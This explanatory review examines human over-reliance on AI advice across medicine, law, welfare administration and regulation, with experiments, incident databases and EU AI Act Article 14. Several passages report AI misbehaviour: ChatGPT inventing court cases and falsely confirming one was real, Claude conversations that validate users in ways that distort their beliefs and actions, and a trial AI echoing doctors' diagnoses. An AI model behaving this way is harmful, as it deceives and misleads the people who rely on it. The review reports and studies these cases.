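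Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians paid too little attention to the AI to become dependent on it, since it made no difference to their results even when it was on.

Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. A change of habit would be easier to reverse than a real loss of skill, but a missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less of what the AI does well and focus on other parts of the job.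 They see this as harmful only if nobody makes sure doctors can still cope when the AI fails. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating, which is a fair description.

### A chatbot that interviewed patients first

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA at two Chinese hospitals, with 2,069 participants and 111 specialists. Before seeing a specialist, patients told the chatbot about their symptoms, and it wrote a report for the doctor with a medical history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it.

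A doctor with three minutes for each patient has a strong incentive to accept a ready-made diagnosis. To find out whether the specialists had done so, Tao and colleagues trained a program to distinguish doctors' notes about patients who had used the chatbot from their notes about other patients. The program did no better than chance, and the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments in the notes did not differ significantly. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

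The comparison of notes is weak evidence about whether doctors accepted the chatbot's diagnosis. They read the report for an average of 15 seconds on the patient's phone, an arrangement the researchers chose so that nobody could paste it into the notes. Doctors who had accepted the diagnosis would therefore still have written their notes in their own words. A program that looks for general differences between two sets of notes might also miss the cases that matter most, where the diagnosis changed, if they were only a few patients out of a hundred.

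When the researchers compared the reports with the notes directly, the chatbot and the doctor agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7 per cent of cases and disagreed in at most 5.7 per cent. In the rest, the doctor had written nothing to compare. The chatbot probably had some influence on the doctors' diagnoses. The high agreement doesn't prove this, but of the 72 doctors who found the chatbot useful for their decisions, 63 said that its suggested diagnoses were one of its most valuable features. Whether it made any diagnosis worse is unknown, because nobody established what was wrong with the patients.

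The trial offers some reassurance that the chatbot did not lead doctors to order many more tests or diagnose many more conditions, because comparing the counts would probably have revealed such large increases.

### A week of conversations with Claude

The professionals in these studies had records to consult. Many people now ask a chatbot about their own lives, where there is no file to look up and often no colleague to ask. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. An automated system rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, so the researchers did not have to read it.

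Suppose someone asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude agrees without knowing the partner's side, the user may come to believe something false. If it tells the user to put self-protection first, that advice may replace the user's own priorities. If it writes an angry message and the user sends it unchanged, they may be doing something they would not otherwise have done.

| Potential distortion | Severe | Mild |
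|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 47 |

At these rates, roughly 1,150 of the week's conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, and roughly 250 had severe potential to distort actions. The rates were much higher on personal subjects. According to Anthropic's published summary, about 9.5 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to distort in one of these ways, compared with almost none about software.

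These figures measure risky conversations, and the harm mostly doesn't show up in the conversations themselves. Only about 0.6 per cent of the conversations about relationships contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. The true figure could be higher, because someone who sends a message may never report how it went, or lower, because the person might have sent an angry message without any help.

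Sharma and colleagues separate distortion from deference, and don't count a user who follows good advice without question as having lost anything. So their rates don't measure over-trust, and they depend as much on what Claude wrote as on how far people believed it. But Anthropic reports that users in the risky conversations typically asked what to do or what to write, and accepted the answer with little resistance.

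Among users who rated their conversation, thumbs-up ratings were more common than average when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words or value judgements, and some wrote that they regretted it. But users who had apparently acted on a false belief still gave high ratings, so a company that judged its chatbot by user satisfaction would miss these cases.

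Among the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Users choose which conversations to rate, so the increase may reflect a change in who gives feedback. Anthropic also makes the chatbot, and one of its models rated the severity of the cases, although the researchers checked those ratings against human ones.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

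Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of families as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. An algorithm accounts for only part of what happened, though people often cite the scandal as a case of officials trusting one too much.

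Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model from 2013 to choose which applications for benefits to examine. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications which features went with errors, and gave each new application a risk score. One of the features was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for review.

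The Dutch official did not see why the model had given an application a high score, and so had nothing specific to challenge. The Allegheny staff also saw only a number, but they were in a better position because they had the call to go on and their job was to decide whether the family needed attention at all. The Dutch official could look through the application for mistakes, but someone who searches a file that a computer has flagged as risky will often find one. If the results of such reviews were then used as new training examples, the model could have learned that the people it flagged were more likely to make mistakes, when officials had only checked their applications more closely.

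In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority had processed nationality data unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, both in the model and elsewhere. It fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros in 2021. A reviewer could not have corrected this by being more sceptical of individual scores, because each flagged application might contain a real mistake, and nobody opened the files of Dutch citizens who had made similar mistakes.

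*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, describes how the law, and the way officials and judges applied it, made the consequences of a flag catastrophic. The tax authority took an all-or-nothing view of the rules, so a parent who had received 10,000 euros and could not prove paying the last 200 euros of their own contribution might have to repay all 10,000. It often denied affordable repayment plans to parents it believed had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The committee blamed ministers, parliament, officials and judges, and concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

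Some of the worst treatment began with people's suspicions, not with the model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped the benefits of more than 200 families because they all used a childcare agency that the team suspected of fraud. The National Ombudsman condemned this in 2017. The team had applied its suspicion to every family on the agency's books without examining each one.

The model mattered most in determining which families suffered, and the severity of the harm depended mostly on policy and law. Even if the model had been perfectly accurate, the same law would still have made families repay everything over small mistakes. Under a proportionate law, a family wrongly flagged by the same poor model would have faced an unpleasant review and perhaps a small bill. Few people would have lost their homes, although the discrimination would have remained, which is a serious harm in itself.

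Trust in the model may still have influenced the review. To measure its effect, investigators would need to know how often officials found fault with flagged applications that they would have approved without the flag. Even officials who distrusted the model had little room to reach a different result, because a rule made any missing receipt a reason to reclaim the whole benefit.

### Court filings with invented cases

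Lawyers who file invented court decisions are a clearer case of over-trust, because no law or policy stops them from checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury on a flight. His lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions in his favour. A colleague signed the filing without reading the decisions it cited. The airline's lawyers said they could not find the cases, and the court ordered copies. The passenger's lawyers then supplied text that ChatGPT had also invented.

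The lawyer had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. He told the court that he had thought of ChatGPT as a kind of search engine and had not imagined that it could make cases up. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, quotes the judge's finding that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. Over-trust explains the first filing much better than the lawyers' conduct after the other side told them the cases could not be found.

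Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, most often a citation. At the end of 2025 it held 712 decisions, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It held 1,398 by early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. The database grew by about five decisions a day both before and after early May, much faster than in 2025, but the pace had stopped rising.

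In October, Vaquill AI counted 1,492 entries from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Most of these lawyers received light penalties or none. Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a payment. The median payment was 3,000 dollars and the largest was about 110,000 dollars. In several cases the penalty depended on how honest the lawyer was afterwards. A federal appeals court that imposed a 2,500-dollar penalty in February 2026 wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor measure of how much a lawyer over-trusted the AI.

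Clients can lose far more than their lawyers when a filing contains AI errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal.

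A lawyer with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists in a few minutes. If the check takes 25 dollars of the lawyer's time and prevents a loss of 3,000 dollars, it is worth its cost when the chance of being caught with an invented case is above 1 in 120. The risk can easily be higher. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues finding that even AI research tools made for lawyers gave false information in 17 to 33 per cent of answers. Not all of those errors are invented cases, but a lawyer who looked up each citation would catch many of the others too.

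Ignorance is a good explanation of why lawyers skipped the check in 2023, but a poor one for 2026, after three years of publicity. Some lawyers may have thought that the danger was limited to ChatGPT. ChatGPT is the tool named most often in the US entries, but 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers. In one case from April 2026, a lawyer had used CoCounsel, a product of the legal publisher Westlaw, and the court warned that the risk remained even with tools from trusted legal companies. A well-known name is some evidence of quality, but little evidence that a particular citation is real.

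Others seem to have assumed that checking was somebody else's job. The lawyer who signed the *Mata* filing had relied on his colleague. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which one of three lawyers said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that all three had broken the rules but fined only the other two. Even judges can miss the errors. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in the case of Hannah Payne, and Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and the judge as sources of the invented or misrepresented cases.

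Opposing lawyers usually have the strongest motive to check citations, since they gain by exposing a false one. This protection may weaken as AI spreads. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a dispute after finding that each side was using AI.

Pressure of time and money probably matters too. Stanford CIS, Stanford University's internet law centre, examined 114 cases involving lawyers and found that the lawyers overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. These lawyers have fewer colleagues to read a draft and may have more limited database subscriptions. But large firms may also be better at correcting mistakes before a judge writes about them, so the difference between small and large firms in how often lawyers skip the check may be smaller than it looks.

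The form of the error also makes it easy to miss. Before chatbots, a full citation with a court, a date and a page number was a sign that someone had found the case and looked at it, so lawyers had good reason to trust a precise citation more than a vague one. AI can produce precise citations without looking up the case, so relying on precision now misleads lawyers.

Checking a citation may be hard for people representing themselves, who account for 59 per cent of the US entries, because they may have no legal database and may not know how to read a citation. A chatbot may be the only legal help they can afford, so using it could be sensible even if it sometimes invents a case. Courts seem to take this into account, since the database records only a warning for many of these litigants.

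### Missing denominators and missing first judgements

Nobody knows how many court filings used AI and contained no false citations, or how many contained false ones that no one noticed. If US lawyers filed 100,000 documents with AI's help in the first nine months of 2026, the 361 entries would amount to about one in 280, and if they filed 10 million, about one in 28,000. The first rate would suggest that lawyers often fail to check AI's citations, and the second that they nearly always check them.

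The growth in entries is equally hard to interpret. Lawyers may have become more careless, or more of them may be using AI with the same care as before. Judges and opponents have also learned what to look for, and Charlotin has built a program that detects invented references. Better detection would increase the count even if lawyers were checking more than they used to.

Incident collections also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone can check whether a cited court decision exists, but if a lawyer drops a strong argument because an AI suggested it, there is no false citation to find and no database entry. Rejections of good advice also go unrecorded, as when a lawyer distrusts an AI and misses a real case that would have won the appeal. Incident collections therefore make over-reliance look more common than under-reliance.

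Routine records do include the uneventful decisions, but they seldom show what a person would have decided without the system. The Allegheny researchers could overcome this limitation only because of the fault.

Records also don't always show how a decision turned out. In Allegheny, social workers found out which families needed help only when staff had sent someone to look. When staff closed a report, the researchers could not tell whether an override was wise or dangerous unless the family came to the county's attention again.

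An organisation can get some of the missing information by withholding the system's output in a random sample of cases, much as the Polish centres did by switching their AI off on certain days. Comparing those cases with the rest would show how much the output changes decisions. To find out whether it improves them, the organisation would also have to follow up some cases in which staff decided to do nothing.

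## Remedies that have been tested, and the law on human oversight

An organisation can find out whether its staff over-rely on a system by withholding the system's output in some cases, but this doesn't make them rely on it less. Most of the tested remedies change what people see or when they see it. The system may explain its advice, hold it back until the person has made a first judgement, adapt it to the person's current trust, or state how likely the advice is to be right. Paying people for accuracy also helped in the film experiments, though not nearly enough to undo the harm from wrong advice. Each remedy has a drawback. Most take extra time, and some lead people to reject good advice or accept more bad advice.

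### Explanations

Researchers expected explanations to help because someone who knows what advice is based on should be better able to spot a mistake in it. If the screen listed the facts behind the tired patient's score of 2 per cent, the doctor could see that his weight loss was not among them. She would then know that she should take it into account and that doing so would not count it twice.

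In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, however, explanations made no significant difference on average. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suggested why in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier. When they tested this with mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance on hard mazes, where checking a route the AI had marked took much less effort than finding one. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, which people could solve quickly anyway.

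Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading comprehension experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the task. People simply accepted the AI's answer, which did not surprise Helena Vasconcelos. The image explanations in the pneumonia study had a similar weakness, because clinicians still had to work out what in the highlighted area had influenced the model's output.

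An explanation that people can't easily check may still persuade them. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written rationales. Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely to make the recommended decision, especially when it was to reject. The rationales increased compliance but did not improve the quality of decisions.

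Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports a newer version of the research that is less favourable to explanations. Recommendations alone improved decisions compared with working without AI, but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators who saw rationales were particularly likely to follow wrong advice to reject, so they turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel thought should go forward. An evaluator who wants to check a claim that a proposal is impractical has to reread the proposal and think about it, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. The panel's opinion doesn't prove that the rejected proposals would have succeeded. However, a wrong rejection in the first round usually ends a proposal's chances, while later judges can still reject a weak proposal that gets through.

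Explanations may also change who people think is responsible for the decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. They set up the AI to be wrong half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had most influenced its answer.

Participants who found the AI transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and each of these attitudes was associated with following more wrong advice. When the researchers adjusted for both attitudes, participants who found the AI transparent followed less wrong advice, which is the benefit explanations are meant to have. Overall, the harmful associations outweighed the helpful one.

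This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The researchers randomly assigned explanations but not attitudes, which they measured after the task. Some participants may have said the AI was competent because they had just followed it. In the direct comparison, people who saw explanations switched from right to wrong answers only slightly more often than those who did not, and the difference could have been due to chance. Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards, such as a reminder that the final decision rests with the user, but did not test them in this experiment.

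The form of an explanation may matter as much as whether one is given. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

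| Format | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The last two columns give ranges because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

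Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the AI was right, while a list of five possible diagnoses may have stopped them from thinking of others. The second point is plausible, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the groups saw different mistakes. The AI's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list, five when it gave a single diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step. The mistakes in the lists may have been more convincing, and in three of those seven cases the right answer was further down the list.

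There is even less evidence that radiologists checked the reasoning. They followed correct diagnoses 91 per cent of the time when the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94 per cent of the time when it contained errors. They also followed wrong diagnoses about as often as the group that saw almost no explanation. Asking the model to reason made its diagnoses more accurate, so part of the radiologists' gain in accuracy must have come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage in cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, though this comparison left out many of the cases where AI could make the most difference.

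The model alone also did better than every group of radiologists. On these 20 cases, any explanation that led radiologists to follow the model more often would probably have improved their results, even if it didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

### Making people judge first

A person who has already formed an opinion has something to compare the advice with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The participants had an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. The researchers used three "cognitive forcing" methods, which make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

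Taken together, these methods reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but they didn't eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The methods mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, though other people may have needed the help more.

Later results have been mixed. In the heart-sound experiment, recording a first classification did not improve accuracy overall. In a 2026 trial, Everett and colleagues had 70 doctors work with a version of GPT designed for the purpose, with either the doctor or the AI going first. Each assessed the case, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors were right about 85 per cent of the time when the AI went first and 82 per cent when the doctor went first, compared with 75 per cent for doctors using conventional resources. The difference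 between the two orders was not statistically significant. These overall scores don't show whether either order made doctors better at rejecting wrong advice.

When the doctors went first, the AI sometimes repeated their list of diagnoses instead of giving an independent one. This defeats much of the purpose of a second opinion, because agreement copied from the doctor's answer adds no information. Software can avoid this by making its own assessment from the patient's record before it receives the doctor's.

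Asking for a first judgement can also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming their first ideas, but had little effect afterwards. Doctors who have already settled on an answer may defend it. If a hospital loses patients mostly because nobody thought of the right diagnosis, it might reasonably show the AI's suggestions first.

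Asking for a first judgement also takes time. If each one adds a minute and a doctor sees 30 patients a day, they take half an hour of her day. Asking for one in a random tenth of cases would take three minutes a day. That would do little to protect the other patients, but over several months it would give the clinic enough data to calculate both reliance ratios.

### Adjusting to the user's trust

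The same intervention can help someone who trusts a system too much and harm someone who trusts it too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested software that changes what it shows according to the user's current trust. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each person made 30 decisions, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. After every decision, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

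Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent at other times. People's trust in a particular system, rated moments earlier, therefore seems to predict their reliance on it much better than the older questionnaires about automation in general.

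Srinivasan and Thomason then gave people an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when their trust was above 8. The supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13 to 31 per cent, depending on the task and the AI. The opposing reasons reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10 to 23 per cent. Both methods made people's final decisions more accurate, and they worked well together.

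The doctors became less accurate when they always saw explanations supporting the system's answer, perhaps because some of those answers were wrong. Always showing reasons against the answer helped less than showing them occasionally, possibly because people stopped reading them.

Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. Participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision. In a separate test, a 10-second pause with no new information reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second "thinking" message before the AI's advice did not help. So the supporting explanations probably did more than add a delay, but a plain pause could be a simple substitute for giving reasons against the AI's advice.

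A method that changes people's trust also changes which of their decisions count as low-trust or high-trust, so the researchers were not always comparing similar people in similar situations. Gains were generally smaller across all decisions than when trust was very low or very high.

This approach would be difficult to use in a clinic. The software relied on people reporting their trust after every case, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate it well enough from behaviour alone. Participants also learned the right answer within seconds, while a doctor may wait months to learn whether a patient was ill. Until then, her trust could be high or low for reasons that have little to do with the software's accuracy.

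Software that gives users more supporting explanations when their trust is low also carries a risk, because low trust can be justified. In the science task, people's trust was low more often with a version of the AI that overstated its confidence than with the other versions. The supporting explanations helped there because the AI was still right more often than not. With a less accurate AI, the same design would lead people to drop well-founded doubts.

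### Displayed confidence

A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation, and it can show a person which pieces of advice to check. It works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that advice given with 90 per cent confidence is right about 90 per cent of the time.

An AI's confidence figures need to differ between reliable and unreliable cases as well as be calibrated. If an AI displayed its average accuracy of 90 per cent for every patient, the figure would be correct overall, but the doctor could not tell from it which patients needed more thought. If it displayed a lower figure for the cases where it is weak, she could see where her own judgement might be better.

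SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a test by Ruth Cohen and colleagues. People caught 37.5 per cent of an AI's errors when it displayed its own estimate of how likely it was to be right, and 16.2 per cent when it explained its answer in fluent prose. The first version of the researchers' paper presented this as evidence that explanations persuade people without helping them. In the revised version, posted in August 2026, the differences between the four kinds of support tested were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055). If the kind of support made no difference, differences at least this large would still occur in about one in 18 experiments. Displaying only the estimate may still help people catch more errors, but this needs another test. The revised paper concludes that no single kind of support works for every task.

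Overstated confidence does not always lead to over-reliance. The overconfident AI in the science task averaged about 72 per cent confidence but was right only 64 per cent of the time. People could see its mistakes immediately, and many lost trust in it. In a clinic where mistakes take months to appear, people might keep believing its stated confidence.

Checking the confidence figure that the software displays takes little extra work if a clinic already follows up its patients. Suppose the software showed 90 per cent confidence in its answers for 100 patients last year. If that figure is accurate, roughly 84 to 96 of those answers should have been right, allowing for chance. If only 70 were right, the clinic should correct the figure or remove it. The clinic would have to repeat the check whenever its mix of patients changes.

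### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Legislators have mostly relied on a simpler remedy, requiring a person to oversee the system. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that employers, schools, public authorities and banks use to make decisions about people. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use.

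The article mentions automation bias by name. The people in charge of oversight must be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

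Under the original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for those uses, and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. When Article 14 takes effect for a particular system therefore depends on that amendment.

Making people aware of automation bias is the easiest of these duties to fulfil and probably the least effective. Wrong recommendations still misled the doctors in Pakistan after their 20-hour course on AI. The power to override the system is more valuable, but people also need a way to know when to use it. Matschak and colleagues argue that rules that require more explanation may not be enough either, because explanations can increase over-reliance. They would prefer regulators to focus on whether people rely on the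 system when they should.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation is important because a second reviewer who can see that the first accepted the match may repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

### Whether people can do the job the law gives them

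Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that laws like this require. He reached this conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by comparing what 41 policies expected of people with the evidence on what people can do. He also argues that such policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed systems and by letting agencies and vendors pass the blame for mistakes to front-line staff.

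In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI, but strong evidence that it makes people more willing to adopt AI. If so, requiring oversight could increase the use of a bad system without catching many of its errors.

Human oversight also gets harder as systems improve. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers lose first-hand command of the work as AI does more of it. On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65 per cent correctly and the leading model about 94 per cent. An expert who disagrees with that model on such a question should usually doubt their own answer first.

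Keeping reviewers alert for rare errors is also expensive. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research showing that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as a system becomes more reliable. Suppose a careful review takes effort worth 1 pound, always catches any error, and earns the reviewer a bonus only when it finds one. The bonus has to be at least 10 pounds if one output in ten is wrong, and 1,000 pounds if one in 1,000 is. An employer could reduce the bonus needed by planting known errors among the real cases, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. But reviewers would then spend part of their time on planted errors, which would do no harm if missed.

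Green's conclusion is too general if it means that people can never oversee a system well. The Allegheny hotline staff had their own evidence that could show a score was wrong, while the Dutch officials who reviewed flagged benefit applications had very little. Both arrangements put a person between the software and the decision, so a law that requires only that would treat them as equally safe.

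Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the justification. A clinic, for example, could run a trial in which doctors see some wrong scores for past patients. If the doctors accept nearly all the wrong scores, the clinic would have to improve the software, provide better information for checking it, or stop counting the doctors as a safeguard.

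Defenders of oversight can reply that it is meant to do more than catch errors. Someone who loses a benefit or a job needs a person who can give reasons for the decision, listen to an objection and change the outcome. The AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of many decisions that rely on high-risk systems and significantly affect them. Jovchevski and colleagues made the related argument that a system's good record does not by itself justify a decision about one patient.

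This reply is strongest for appeals, which people may handle well even if they are bad at monitoring. An official who monitors every decision has to find a few errors among thousands of outputs, usually with no hint of where to look, while one who hears an appeal has a single case and a specific complaint, often with evidence that the software never had. The woman wrongly flagged for drug misuse, for example, could have explained that the prescriptions were for her pets.

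But appeals help only people who know that something has gone wrong. The tired patient who goes home with a "low" score has no reason to complain until he gets worse. An appeal also does little if the official or judge hearing it has no power to reach a fair result, as parents found in the Dutch benefits scandal.

An organisation may also formally meet its duty without giving anyone a real chance to disagree. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* asks whether agencies expect officials to interpret an AI's output or merely approve it, and whether explanations have become a "compliance ritual". One way to find out is to look at workload. An official who has to approve 200 decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is rarely long enough to read a file. That official can be named as the person responsible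 for the decisions without having had time to check them.

### When liability rewards deference

The law gives people the power to override AI systems, but it can also make them afraid to use it. In November 2026 Axios reported that doctors who disagree with AI could face legal risk. If a doctor rejects an AI's warning and the patient turns out to be ill, the patient's lawyers can show the jury that the software detected what the doctor missed.

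Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues measured how much difference this makes in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The main versions differed only in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. The table gives the percentage of participants who sided with the patient.

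| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the problem, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Participants judged radiologists considerably more harshly for disagreeing with a correct AI, but agreeing with a wrong one gave radiologists little protection compared with not using AI. This mainly pressures radiologists to act on the AI's warnings. It gives them little reason to accept an all-clear they think is wrong, because participants still often blamed radiologists for a miss that the AI also made.

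This pressure may sometimes be good for patients, because missing a brain bleed is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. But a radiologist who dismisses a warning bears much of the legal risk if she is wrong, while following false alarms mostly burdens her patients and the hospital. She may therefore order another scan even when she is almost certain the AI has mistaken a harmless shadow for a tumour. In a planted-error experiment, this would look like over-trust, although she might not trust the software at all. The Canadian judges and lawyers who doubted tools like COMPAS but preferred to use them gave a similar reason.

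The experiment asked individuals for their reactions to short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and many claims never reach a jury, so the percentages are not forecasts of verdicts. Such reactions may still affect what doctors do, because a doctor deciding whether to override a system has to guess how others would see the decision later.

Telling participants the AI's error rate tended to make them more lenient towards the radiologist. This suggests that courts could reduce the pressure by telling jurors how often the software raises false alarms. If it flags 100 healthy patients for every patient with a bleed, a radiologist who dismissed one warning after looking carefully may have acted reasonably, even though that warning was right. A hospital could support her by recording why doctors override the system and following up what happens to those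 patients. It would then have evidence of whether overrides were usually correct, and not just of the one that led to the lawsuit.
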